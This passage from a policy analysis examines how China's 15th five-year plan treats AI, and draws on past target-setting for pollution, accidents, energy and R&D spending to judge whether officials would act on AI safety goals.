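The safety passage scores its only point because the CAC already handles algorithm registration and security assessments. No agency has a comparable claim to life-cycle risk management or emergency response. The threat to punish deepfakes and privacy breaches scores zero under "consequence" because it applies to offenders, not to officials who fail to build the promised systems.

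AI+ scores well because the State Council named a coordinator and set two dates, though a stricter scorer would deduct a point because it includes a percentage that nobody has defined. The R&D spending target is clearer. It is also the only one of the four with any consequence, since the government must report against it each year, although no official is personally accountable for missing it.

A low score means that nothing in the text itself would make officials act on a passage, but they may still act because of pressure from elsewhere. Chips, for example, score barely higher than safety but are clearly a priority. The drafters call for "unconventional measures" to win breakthroughs in integrated circuits, and officials back the aim through other channels. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, which the research institute MERICS published before the NPC adopted the Outline, cites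 a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management adds, in DigiChina's collection, that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids.

### What the 2026 reports added

In March 2026 the premier, the NDRC and the NPC's Standing Committee each presented a yearly report alongside the Outline. On AI, Premier Li Qiang's report focused mostly on spreading its use. He promised to expand AI+, speed up the use of smart devices and AI agents, and encourage large-scale commercial use in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026). His report was the first to propose a new form of the intelligent economy, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form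 of intelligent economy* (2026). MLex's *China pledges to harness AI for job creation in 2026 policy agenda* (2026) reports that he also pledged to deal with employment problems caused by AI.

In his report, Li also called for "improving AI governance". AI Safety in China found no such language in earlier government work reports and says the phrase may signal more regulation in 2026. The report did not mention general AI. Costigan infers that the leadership considers it important enough for a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

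NDRC's 2026 report made the most specific promise on safety. It called for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework" and for progress on AI legislation. In 2025 the commission had referred briefly to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. NDRC reports each March on the previous year's plan, so its March 2027 report should show what it counts as progress.

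The commission has conflicting aims, since it also coordinates AI+, whose first adoption target is due in 2027. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that its officials held a news conference in November 2026 on deepening the AI+ initiative to create new drivers of growth. MIIT showed slightly more activity on rules. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that at an August press conference, vice minister Xin Guobin said several cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics reviews, and officials reported nearly 200 key AI standards. The officials presented AI mainly as a way to upgrade industry.

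In 2026, the Standing Committee promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. It had made substantively the same promise a year earlier, and the only change was that AI now had its own sentence instead of appearing in a longer list of technologies. AI Safety in China concludes that a comprehensive AI law is not imminent and that legislators will probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did when they revised the Cybersecurity Law.

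### A rise in status, or a signal

Analysts disagree about how much the plan's AI text means. AI Safety in China finds a "meaningful elevation" of AI's status, both as a driver of growth and in the depth of the text on safety, but no sharp break with the policies of 2024 and 2025. In DigiChina's collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 14th plan. AI Safety in China counts 30 in the new plan, so the two must have used different methods, but the increase is large either way.

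Arcesati is more sceptical about AI+ and considers its 70 and 90 percent adoption figures aspirations, not performance indicators that anyone could act on. She thinks the central government uses them to show Party officials and companies where to direct their efforts, while provinces and ministries work out the details in their own plans. Others disagree about the central government's tone on AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, while Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, finds the tone "remarkably subdued".

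The first two readings are compatible because they answer different questions. AI Safety in China compares the new text with older texts and shows that the drafters gave safety more attention. Arcesati considers how officials respond to a number. If she is right, even the 90 percent target works only as a signal, and the safety paragraph is a weaker signal because it has neither a number nor a coordinator.

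Signals can still change behaviour, especially when officials have to choose between them. Suppose a city health department could launch a diagnostic chatbot this year or spend another six months testing it. The launch would count towards the city's record on AI+, but the extra testing would not count towards any national target.

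## Numerical targets and the evaluation of officials

A national target reaches a city health department only if someone assigns the city a task based on it and later checks the result. Chinese governments do this through the target responsibility system, which dates from the 1980s. Each level of government sets targets for the level below and scores that level's leaders on them every year. For a long time, economic growth counted most in these scores. Since the mid-2000s the central government has also used the system for pollution, energy use and accidental deaths, and the results show what a numerical target for AI safety would need before officials acted on it.

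### From a national number to a county's task

Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain, is the best-documented example. In March 2006 the NPC approved the 11th plan, which required a 10 percent cut in national emissions between 2005 and 2010. By May, the national environment agency had signed binding agreements with the provincial governments. The required cuts ranged from zero to more than 25 percent, according to Stoerk (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China*. Each province then set goals for its prefectures, the level between province and county. The prefectures decided how to divide the work among their counties, according to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China*. China had 31 provinces, 333 prefectures and 2,862 counties in 2005.

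Many cities went further on energy saving and gave each county its own target. Jinan, a provincial capital, received a target of 17 percent for 2011–2015 and assigned the same 17 percent to all ten of its counties and districts, both urban and rural. Kostka and Goron (2020) report this case in *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* and find that such crude division was common. Local planners seldom had the data to do better. One city official, who managed water targets alone and had no time to visit companies, told them, "my main job is to sit in my office and write documents".

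To meet its targets, a local government has to make companies change what they do. China Daily (2010) reported that in September 2010 the steel city of Tangshan set production limits for each of its 30 plants that required an average cut of 4 percent, and threatened to cut off power and water to any plant that exceeded its limit.

Whether a mayor acts on a target depends on official evaluation, the scoring that affects promotion. Local leaders have far more tasks than they can attend to. Jin, Andersson and Zhang (2016), in *Air Pollution Control Policies in China*, explain that their ranking depends largely on economic growth and a short list of "veto" targets. A leader who misses a veto target cannot be promoted, however good the rest of the record. Birth control was an early veto target.

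The pressure is greatest on the Party secretary, the most senior official in any locality, and on the mayor or governor, because they control staff and money. An environment bureau can do little without them. One bureau employee, quoted in *Local Governance in China*, said of a local river, "The one who should go swim is the party secretary".

For sulphur dioxide, leaders who missed a yearly target were ordered to fix the problem by a deadline, and those who missed the five-year target faced the veto. Officials who repeatedly miss such targets can also lose pay or, in the worst case, their posts. The Party and the administration, not the courts, impose these penalties.

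The central government still uses numerical targets to evaluate officials. In April 2026 it issued rules for scoring every province on carbon emissions, starting with that year's results. NDRC runs the assessment under the guidance of the Central Organization Department, the Party's personnel office, according to the text in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法》* (2026). The indicators include total emissions and the use of coal and oil. MERICS's *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* describes the rules as tying the career prospects of top provincial leaders to climate goals.

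### Sulphur dioxide: the same target in two plans

The 10th plan (2001–2005) also set a target of cutting sulphur dioxide by 10 percent, but emissions rose by 28 percent. Under the 11th plan, which had the same target, they fell by 14 percent. Schreifels, Fu and Wilson (2012), in *Sulfur dioxide control in China*, attribute the improvement to six changes: better-chosen policy tools, political accountability, checks on reported emissions, support from the leadership, fewer targets, and political and financial rewards. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

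Under the 10th plan, polluting was cheaper than cleaning up. In 2005 a company paid a fee of 0.63 yuan for each kilogram of sulphur dioxide it released, while removing a kilogram cost a coal-fired power plant 4 to 6 yuan. Jin and colleagues add that some environment bureaus depended on the fees to fund their daily work.

According to *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018), in late 2005 the central government made sulphur dioxide the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. Emissions still rose by 1.9 percent in 2006. Provincial governments compiled the emissions figures themselves by multiplying the coal burned by an assumed sulphur content, and Jin and colleagues cite field evidence that local officials manipulated them.

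From 2007 the central government took over control of pollution data from the provinces. Regional inspection centres began to check each project that a province reported. The environment agency became a full ministry in March 2008, and by May the largest polluters had automatic monitors that sent it readings.

Stoerk used sulphur dioxide measurements from an American satellite launched in 2004 to compare provinces with strict and lenient targets. Over the whole plan, provinces with stricter targets did cut emissions more, in line with the official account. But unlike in the official account, the cuts began only in 2008, once the government could check them.

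Before then, officials had complied mainly in words. Stoerk counted references to air pollution in provincial governments' annual reports. Provinces with stricter targets mentioned it more often, especially when praising their own past work, and the increase was particularly clear in the years just before proper monitoring began. Stoerk interprets the mismatch as misreporting. Some delay would have occurred even with honest effort, because power plants need time to install cleaning equipment and learn to run it, but that doesn't explain why officials praised work that the satellite could not detect.

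The eventual cuts came mostly from coal-fired power, an unusually easy industry to control. Five state-owned groups ran most of it, and their managers wanted promotion as much as mayors did. The technology for removing sulphur was mature, and the government paid plants that used it an extra 0.015 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which made using it slightly profitable. To close small, dirty plants, local governments revoked their licences, had utilities disconnect their power and water, and sent police if necessary.

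Chen, Li and Lu find that the new evaluation reduced emissions but also slowed GDP growth. Local leaders therefore gave up some of the growth that had previously won them promotion, which is strong evidence that the evaluation changed their incentives.

Rural areas also fared worse than urban ones. For every 1 percent cut required of a prefecture, its rural counties cut 0.71 percent less than its urban ones, and rural residents became 0.35 percent more likely than urban residents to report a recent illness. Chen, Han and colleagues find no bias against rural areas in the central or provincial targets. The gap arose when prefectures chose where to make the cuts, which was not part of their evaluation.

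### Ceilings on accidental deaths

Accidents are a closer parallel to AI safety than sulphur emissions are, because they happen partly by chance and officials can hide them. In 2004 the central government began setting yearly ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, with separate ceilings for categories such as road crashes and fires. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the programme in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

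Fisman and Wang test for manipulation by comparing each reported count with its ceiling. If a province's ceiling is 1,000 road deaths and officials count honestly, a total of 1,005 should be about as common as one of 995. Instead, they found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with far fewer provinces reporting totals just above it than just below. Officials can reduce the true number near the end of the year, for example by closing mines, but they can hardly stop accidents exactly at the limit. Manipulation is therefore the more likely explanation, although the pattern doesn't show how many deaths went unreported.

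Deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials incentives for safety, which suggests that the pressure works better when it extends to lower-level officials. But part of that larger fall may be in reporting rather than in actual deaths, because it appears in the same reported counts. Each year's ceiling depended partly on the previous year's deaths, so Fisman and Wang also checked whether provinces inflated the count in good years to avoid a stricter ceiling the next year. They found no evidence of this.

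In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman declined to call strong incentives good or bad. He advised anyone designing them to imagine being the safety inspector, who can respond by making work safer or by manipulating the measure.

### The power cuts of 2010

The 11th plan also required China to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20 percent by 2010. China had cut it by 15.61 percent by the end of 2009, but it rose slightly in the first half of 2010, according to Steel Times International's *Chinese power cuts reduce steel output*. Some local leaders then shut off electricity to try to meet the target in the remaining six months.

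Some counties in Hebei province had saved 0.9 percent by June against a target of 6.6 percent for the year. They cut power for long periods to factories, traffic lights and hospitals, according to local officials cited in The Diplomat's *Saving Energy, China Style* (2010). *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets* reported that officials in Jiangsu ordered electronics factories to close for five days in every two weeks. After public anger, the NDRC scolded local governments for punishing ordinary citizens, according to Industrial Distribution's *China improves energy efficiency by 20% in five years*.

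Some of the final results look suspiciously close to their targets. In the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Achievements of Energy Conservation Targets by Region*, Shanghai and Liaoning reported 20.00 and 20.01 percent against targets of 20, and Jilin reported 22.04 against a target of 22. Beijing, by contrast, reported 26.59 against a target of 20. Results this close to the target could come from adjusted figures, as with the death ceilings, but also from local governments that cut power only until they reached the target.

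Jin (2013) concludes that the target responsibility system was crucial to the energy savings, but calls the forced power cuts illegal and notes doubts about the credibility of the results. The targets did not measure safety failures such as a hospital losing electricity.

### What made officials act

Four conditions distinguish the cases in which officials did the work from those in which they mostly produced paperwork: the outcome was measurable, whoever was responsible for it had the power to change it, missing the target could block promotion, and someone else measured the result.

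| Case | Measurable outcome | Owner | Veto or block on promotion | Independent measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, 2001–2005 | Yes | Weak | No | No | Emissions rose 28 percent |
| Sulphur dioxide, 2006–2007 | Yes | Provincial and city leaders | Yes | No | More talk, no cuts visible by satellite |
| Sulphur dioxide, 2008–2010 | Yes | Provincial and city leaders | Yes | Yes | Real cuts |
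| Accidental deaths, from 2004 | Yes | Provincial leaders, in places city leaders | Yes | Weak | Reported deaths stop just below the ceiling |
| Energy use, 2006–2010 | Yes | Provincial and city leaders | Yes | Weak, mostly company reports | Roughly met, partly through power cuts |

Numerical targets get officials to deliver what is measured and little else. China met its sulphur dioxide target, but Jin and colleagues found that air quality hardly improved, because fine particles and ozone were getting worse and no target covered them. Even when a target measures the right thing, officials ease off once they are sure of meeting it. Using daily readings from Chinese cities, *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found that the air became significantly dirtier after a city had secured its target for the year.

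It is hard to hold leaders responsible for a target because they change posts. Provincial leaders in Stoerk's study stayed in a post for two years on average, so many had left before a five-year result came in. In August 2026 the central government issued revised rules that make local Party and government heads responsible for life for environmental damage, including a marked environmental decline during their term, according to Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法》* (2026).

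Vetoes work only while there are few of them. Kostka and Goron count five binding environmental targets in the 11th plan and twelve in the 13th, most of them with veto status. A new target for AI safety would compete with these for the same leaders' attention. The timing may be favourable in one respect, because the Party ran a campaign from February to July 2026 to change how officials judge success. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* describes the campaign as part of a longer move away from scoring officials largely on GDP.

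Independent measurement needs constant protection from tampering. Local environment bureaus at first operated China's 1,497 centrally managed air-quality stations. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore handed the stations over to six private companies that it chose and paid itself.

Cities responded by giving business to the companies that monitored them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the chance of a city's monitor holding a contract from that city rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The rise came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. Regulators also took less action against polluters near the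 stations. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion cancelled at least 65 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed such contracts.

### Rare harms and private developers

One could object that none of this applies to frontier AI risk. Sulphur emissions and road deaths occur every day, but there may be no severe AI accidents to count before a catastrophic one. Officials could also miss a dangerous capability in a model. And most developers are private companies, which don't answer to the Party's personnel office.

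The most serious of these difficulties is that severe AI incidents are rare. Suppose the chance of one in China is 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through a five-year plan without one is then 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. If careless officials let the yearly risk double, that chance falls only to 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. A target of "no severe incidents" would therefore reward careless officials nearly as often as careful ones. In workplace safety, regulators can learn from thousands of smaller accidents, but smaller AI incidents, such as leaked data or a fraudulent deepfake, may have little to do with the causes of a catastrophe.

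Planners would have to score precautions, such as tests before release or limits on who can use a model, instead of outcomes. Precautions are easier to fake. A power company can install cleaning equipment and leave it switched off, and a developer can write a safety procedure that nobody follows.

Hidden harm need not rule out numerical targets, since sulphur dioxide emissions were also hidden from the central government until it installed monitors. The equivalent for AI would be a testing body that can examine models directly and take its own samples. Access would be harder to get, because a satellite can measure a power plant without permission, but a tester needs the developer to hand over the model. The developer could also hand over a safer version than the one it uses.

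Private ownership matters less than the objection assumes. In cities under special acid-rain controls, Maurel and Pernet find that the private sector drove the cuts in sulphur dioxide, and that industries dominated by state-owned firms responded 42 percent less to the new evaluation. This is consistent with the large role of state-owned power companies, since the industry that pollutes most can supply most of the cuts even if it responds weakly. Tangshan's treatment of its steel plants also suggests that a Chinese city has many ways to compel a private firm when its leaders are at risk.

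Geography is a bigger problem, because official evaluation holds leaders responsible for what happens in their own territory. A company can build a model in one city and serve users in every province, so the host city gets the jobs and taxes while most of the harm falls elsewhere. Sulphur also drifts across provincial borders, and Jin and colleagues criticise a system that gave neighbouring provinces little reason to cooperate. A national regulator that can hold back a model's release is better placed than a mayor to prevent such harm, but the Party's scoring of local leaders gives such a regulator little incentive to act.

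Engineers also knew how to cut sulphur emissions, so once leaders wanted cuts, engineers could tell them which equipment to buy and which plants to close. There is not yet an equally reliable way for a mayor to stop an advanced model from helping someone build a weapon.

### Three indicators in a hypothetical city

Suppose the State Council nevertheless sets targets for AI safety, with a veto attached, and assigns them to a city whose companies run 40 AI models. Thirty-six are simple, such as customer-service chatbots, and four are advanced enough to help someone plan a cyberattack. By 2030 the city must assess 90 percent of its models, cut reported incidents from 100 a year to 70, and reach a 95 percent pass rate on a safety evaluation.

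Suppose a city has 40 AI models and a target of assessing 90 percent of them. Checking a simple chatbot with a questionnaire takes a day, while properly testing an advanced model takes a team three months. The city can reach exactly 90 percent by sending out 36 questionnaires, without examining any of the four models that could do serious damage. It could raise the percentage further by registering each minor update of a chatbot as a new model and attaching a copy of the old assessment.

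Officials can cut reported incidents from 100 to 70 by defining "incident" more narrowly, recording three related cases as one, or asking companies to settle complaints privately. This resembles the way reported deaths stop just below the ceiling. Underreporting could even increase the risk, because the early-warning system promised in the Outline needs those reports. A target for more reports wouldn't help, since companies could reach any number by reporting brief outages.

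**Evaluation pass rate.** Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one test run out of five, and the rules allow three attempts and count the best one. The chance of failing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the model passes 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent on a single run. If all 40 models were like this, the city would expect to pass comfortably, even though every model would give a dangerous answer one time in five. Developers could also train their models on the test questions, or the city could choose an easier test.

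Officials could meet all three targets without lying, so gaming them would be harder to police than blocking an air sensor. A better design would borrow from the sulphur dioxide case. The central government could require tests of the four advanced models before any of the others counted. It could send testers from outside the province, pay them itself, and forbid them to take other work from the city or its companies. The testers would choose the questions and dates without notice and examine the version customers use, and every failed run would count.

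The city's incident score could depend on how many incidents outsiders found that the city had not reported. The veto would then punish concealment, and a mayor would not be penalized for promptly reporting a serious failure.

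## How well plans predict spending and results

Few priorities in a five-year plan come with a veto target, so funding is the usual sign that officials intend to act on a priority. For a priority to succeed, the plan has to lead to more spending, the money has to go to its stated purpose, and the work it funds has to produce the intended result. Chinese statistics are fairly good on total spending, patchy on what the money bought, and of little help in judging whether the spending worked.

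### Research targets, met and missed

Every Outline since the 11th has included a numerical target for research and development (R&D), shown below. The results come from the yearly communiqués on science spending that the statistics bureau issues with MOST and the finance ministry. The growth rates for the first three of these plans are calculated from the totals in those communiqués. All growth rates are in current prices.

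| Plan | R&D target | R&D result | Growth in R&D spending per year | Target for basic research's share of R&D | Share in the plan's last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th (2006–2010) | 2 percent of GDP | 1.76 percent: missed | 23.6 percent | No headline target | 4.6 percent |
| 12th (2011–2015) | 2.2 percent of GDP | 2.07 percent: missed | 14.9 percent | No headline target | 5.1 percent |
| 13th (2016–2020) | 2.5 percent of GDP | 2.40 percent: missed | 11.5 percent | No headline target | 6.0 percent |
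| 14th (2021–2025) | Growth above 7 percent a year | 10.0 percent a year, reaching 2.80 percent of GDP: met | 10.0 percent | Above 8 percent | 7.21 percent: missed |

China missed its target for R&D spending as a share of GDP in three plans in a row, though spending grew quickly throughout. The widest miss came in the 11th plan, when spending nearly tripled but GDP also grew very fast. In the next two plans, spending grew more slowly but came closer to the target because GDP growth also slowed. The target is therefore a rather poor measure of officials' effort on research.

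For the 14th plan, the drafters switched to a target for R&D spending growth, adding only that they would try to keep R&D's share of GDP above its level in the previous plan. Growth easily beat the target, according to 刘 (2026), *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势*, which reports the statistics bureau's own interpretation of the figures. In the 15th plan the target is again more than 7 percent a year, this time at constant prices. Growth by that measure was 9.1 percent in 2025, so it could slow by about two points and still meet the target. If GDP grew by 4.75 percent a year and R&D by exactly 7 percent, R&D would reach about 3.1 percent of GDP in 2030.

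Meeting this target would be weak evidence about the government's own budget, because companies carried out 77.4 percent of China's R&D in 2025 and accounted for 73.7 percent of that year's growth. Government spending on science and technology, a broader category than R&D, rose by only 4.4 percent, while total R&D spending rose by 8.2 percent. These figures are in 国家统计局's latest yearly communiqué, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), and in 刘's report. The company figures may be overstated, because tax breaks and grants give firms a reason to label ordinary work as research.

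Basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind, is a better test of the government's intentions. Universities and government institutes do most of it, and they accounted for almost 89 percent of the growth in basic research spending in 2025. The 14th Outline aimed to raise basic research's share of R&D spending above 8 percent. Spending on it nearly doubled over the five years, to 283 billion yuan, but the share reached only 7.21 percent. Meeting the target would have taken another 31 billion yuan. The share fell short partly because company spending on product development, which makes up most of R&D, also grew quickly.

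Basic research's share of R&D spending missed the 14th plan's target. In March 2026 the science minister, Yin Hejun, gave a preliminary figure of 7.08 percent and presented it as the first time the share had passed 7 percent, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The Outline approved that month states that China accomplished the "principal objectives and tasks" of the 14th plan, and its table of main targets has no figure for basic research. Officials can therefore declare a plan successful after missing one of its numerical targets, and can leave that number out of the next plan's targets.

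Revisions to GDP also change how far a plan appears to have missed its target. 谷 reports in *从0.44个百分点看科技创新“加速度”* that R&D's share of GDP rose by 0.44 percentage points over the 14th plan. That implies a 2020 share of 2.36 percent, compared with the 2.40 percent first published, so the 13th plan missed its target by slightly more than it first appeared.

### The 2006–2020 science plan

The longest test of Chinese science planning is the 2006 National Medium- and Long-Term Programme for Science and Technology Development, which launched the sixteen megaprojects and ran for fifteen years. The five-year plans of the period supplied much of its detail. The government's targets for 2020 were to raise R&D spending to 2.5 percent of GDP, have technical progress account for 60 percent of economic growth, reduce dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less, and rank among the top five countries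 in invention patents and in citations of scientific papers.

Apart from R&D spending, the results look good. By the official measure, technical progress accounted for 59.5 percent of growth in 2019, up from 40.9 percent in 2003. China rose from 13th to 2nd in the world for citations, and from 13th to 3rd for patents filed in the United States, Europe and Japan together. Dependence on foreign technology had fallen to 31.2 percent in 2016, when the government stopped using the indicator because it was misleading.

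China's official measure of dependence on foreign technology was misleading because it compared technology imports with domestic R&D. It fell whenever R&D grew faster than imports, even if companies were paying more each year for foreign patents. China's payments for foreign intellectual property rose from 6.6 billion dollars in 2006 to 37.8 billion in 2020.

The programme also called on governments to provide 40 percent of all R&D funding between 2010 and 2020. They provided 21.7 percent in 2011 and about 20 percent in 2019. Government funding grew, but company spending grew much faster. Total national R&D spending came close to its target, but the government share, which depended directly on public budgets, fell far short.

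The megaprojects had mixed results. Those for crewed spaceflight and lunar exploration, Earth observation satellites and large passenger aircraft made clear progress. Each had a specific goal, and the state was the main customer or could direct the customers. The integrated circuit project had to serve private firms in a fast-moving world market, and worked more as a fund for many separate projects. China's trade deficit in chips more than doubled in the decade after 2005. Two medical projects, on new drugs and on infectious diseases, had goals so broad that it was hard to judge their progress.

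A state programme on AI safety would resemble the chip project more than the Moon landings, because it too would depend on private firms and lack an agreed measure of success.

### Whether the money reaches its purpose

In 2014 Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who study Chinese science policy, published an analysis of central R&D budgets in the journal *Science*. They were able to do this because Beijing had recently begun to require central agencies to publish annual reports. Sun and Cao found that many agencies were handing out research money with weak coordination and little transparency, according to the University of Nottingham's *China's reform of R&D budget management doesn't go far enough* (2014). Programmes overlapped, and some agencies rushed to spend their funds. The government also reported R&D as part of its broader spending on science and technology, so outsiders could not easily tell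 how much went to R&D.

China's R&D spending shifted away from science during years when plans were promoting innovation. Between 1995 and 2011, basic research fell from 5.2 to 4.7 percent of R&D spending, and applied research, which looks for ways to use new knowledge, fell from 26.4 to 11.8 percent. Sun and Cao attributed the shift partly to an innovation policy that favoured product development. Basic research's share has since recovered, but applied research's share was still only 11.3 percent in 2025.

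Part of the problem is that the government collects figures on public R&D only from the organisations that spend the money, according to Hong (2016), who calls the result a "guesstimation" at best. Sun and Cao (2023), in *Funding*, tried again to open what they call the "black box" of central R&D spending, this time by looking at both who funds research and who performs it.

In late 2014 the State Council began to merge its research programmes into five types. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, this was meant to reduce waste and fragmentation, and the government also introduced performance-based evaluations from 2015. The largest of the five, the National Key R&D Programmes, are meant to link basic research to commercial use, but their projects last only three to five years. Few teams can go from a new idea to a product in that time, so applicants have good reason to propose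 work that is already close to market. An agency can therefore spend its full budget for fundamental research and get mostly development work.

Some of the money was stolen. In 2014, before the reform, Quartz reported that more than 50 leading scientists had been implicated in embezzling as much as hundreds of millions of yuan from state research projects. Guangdong province had allocated 450 million yuan to developing LED lighting, and a former deputy director of its science department was accused of skimming money from the project. These cases are more than a decade old and don't show how common theft is today, but they show why a published allocation is poor evidence that the work was done.

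### Guidance funds: announced and raised

Since 2005 governments have also paid for industrial priorities through guidance funds, which combine public money with private capital to invest in companies. By early 2020 they had set up 1,741 funds with a combined announced target of 11 trillion yuan (about 1.55 trillion dollars), according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021), which draws on Chinese-language sources. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the target.

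*Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, counts more than 1,800 funds by 2021 and finds notable gaps between ambition and outcome. The amount raised is uncertain. The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* quotes two data firms' estimates for 2019 of 4 trillion yuan across 1,686 funds and 2 trillion yuan across 1,311.

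A 10-billion-yuan AI fund launched by a city has probably raised about half of that amount, and how much it has invested since has to be checked separately. Fund managers have to earn a return as well as serve policy, so they have a reason to choose companies with good commercial prospects, but work such as testing models for dangerous abilities rarely has paying customers.

### Reading three million documents

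Case studies like these cover a few programmes each. Economists have recently tried to study Chinese industrial policy as a whole by using AI models to read government documents. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) began with 3 million documents (3.3 million in a later version) that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. Most came from a legal database hosted by Peking University, and the rest from government websites.

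They first had large language models decide which documents were industrial policy. A document qualified if it set out specific government measures to change the long-term structure of the economy by targeting particular industries or activities. General reforms and short-term crisis relief did not count. This left about 770,000 documents. For each one, the models recorded the industries it targeted, whether it supported or restrained them, the tools it used, such as subsidies or cheap land, and how the government planned to carry out the policy.

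Language models sometimes invent answers, especially about long texts. Fang and colleagues therefore split difficult questions into smaller ones, made the models quote the passage behind each answer, and checked that the quoted words appeared in the document. For the most important tasks, they combined the answers of several models and checked a random sample by hand. Searching titles for 518 keywords found fewer than half as many policies as their method did, and many of the hits were about other subjects, such as poverty relief or internal administration.

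The central government issued 13 percent of the industrial policies, while provinces and cities issued 83 percent. A study limited to the national five-year plans therefore misses most of the text that companies have to deal with. Subsidies appear in 41 percent of the documents and targets in 48 percent.

Fang and colleagues then matched the documents with tax records from more than a million firms for 2008 to 2020. In industries that a city supported, firms received about 6 percent more in subsidies on average and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term loans. Those averages include firms that entered after the support began. When they followed the same firms over time, the differences fell to 1.8 percent for subsidies and 1.1 percentage points for loans. The averages also showed a lower tax rate, but that difference disappeared. Written support is therefore associated with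 more subsidies and loans, but the difference is small for firms already in business.

The link to performance is weaker still. More firms entered the supported industries, but productivity rose only briefly, and the effect depended on the policy tool. R&D support was associated with the largest productivity gains, while policies that encouraged new firms to enter were associated with losses. Cities that took up an industry late attracted less capital than the first cities to do so, and their firms' revenue and profit rose less or even fell. Fang and colleagues think the late cities added to overcapacity and were worse at choosing industries and tools.

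Before 2013, the industries a city targeted had little to do with those the central government targeted. Since then the link has been clear, though cities still follow their province more closely than Beijing. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents and found that industrial policies imposed from above tend to suit local conditions poorly and do less for industrial growth. When localities choose their own policies, competition among officials distorts which ones spread, but Luo and colleagues estimate that the losses from centralising have been much larger than the benefits.

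### What a reader can learn from policy text

Large collections of policy documents are good evidence of what officials want others to do. Researchers can see when a phrase first appears, how fast it spreads, which governments add a subsidy or a deadline, and which only repeat wording from higher levels of government. If a safety priority were really spreading, provinces and cities should be issuing documents that name a responsible office, a policy tool and a source of money.

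The same researchers can't see whether governments carry out their plans. If a city writes that it will inspect chip factories every quarter, a language model will correctly record an inspection scheme even if no inspector visits. Fang and colleagues' checks catch invented quotations, but they don't detect plans that a government writes but doesn't carry out, such as provinces' sulphur dioxide plans before 2008. Researchers also can't read what governments don't publish, which probably includes a good deal about military AI and state security.

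Chinese policy language also makes programmes hard to count. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, note that national schemes are often hidden under abstract slogans such as "bridging short boards" (fixing weak links). Many refer to other policies or extend earlier ones. A search may therefore count one programme several times, or miss it because its official name has changed.

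This is why Fang and colleagues needed the tax authority's separate records of subsidies to test whether support on paper reached firms. For most other priorities, outsiders have to piece together similar evidence from project awards, staff numbers or test reports.

### Did the plan bring the money?

Even if fields named in a plan receive more money afterwards, the plan may not have caused the increase. Drafters often choose fields that are already growing or already funded, and those fields would probably have received more money anyway. Much of the evidence on how plans are written suggests that this selection problem is serious.

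The 15th Outline, for example, draws on AI+, and the science megaprojects that the government announced in 2016, with a 2030 horizon, built on those of the 2006 programme. Similarly, Fang and colleagues find that cities tend to support industries in which they are already strong compared with the rest of their province. They call their findings "only descriptive" because they did not separate the effect of a policy from the reasons for choosing it.

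Timing gives some, but mixed, evidence on whether policies cause subsidies and new firms to increase. Subsidies to firms rise in the years after a city issues a supportive policy, as they should if the policy brings the money. But the number of new firms starts to rise a year before the policy appears. Investors may have heard that support was coming, or the city may have backed an industry that was already growing.

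As a rough national example, basic research's share of R&D spending rose by about 1 percentage point during the 13th plan, which had no headline target for it, and by 1.2 points during the 14th, which did. The State Council had also told ministries to strengthen basic research in 2018, before the target existed. If the earlier trend would have continued anyway, the target added at most about 0.2 of the 1.2 points.

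A better test would compare the fields named in the Outline with similar fields that nearly made it in. Ministries propose many more topics than the Outline can hold, and some that were left out must have had about the same funding and momentum as some that got in. Suppose two such fields had been growing at the same rate and each received 100 million yuan a year before the plan. Five years later, the named field receives 200 million and the other 170 million. The 30 million gap between them is a fairer estimate of the plan's effect than the 100 million from a simple before-and-after comparison.

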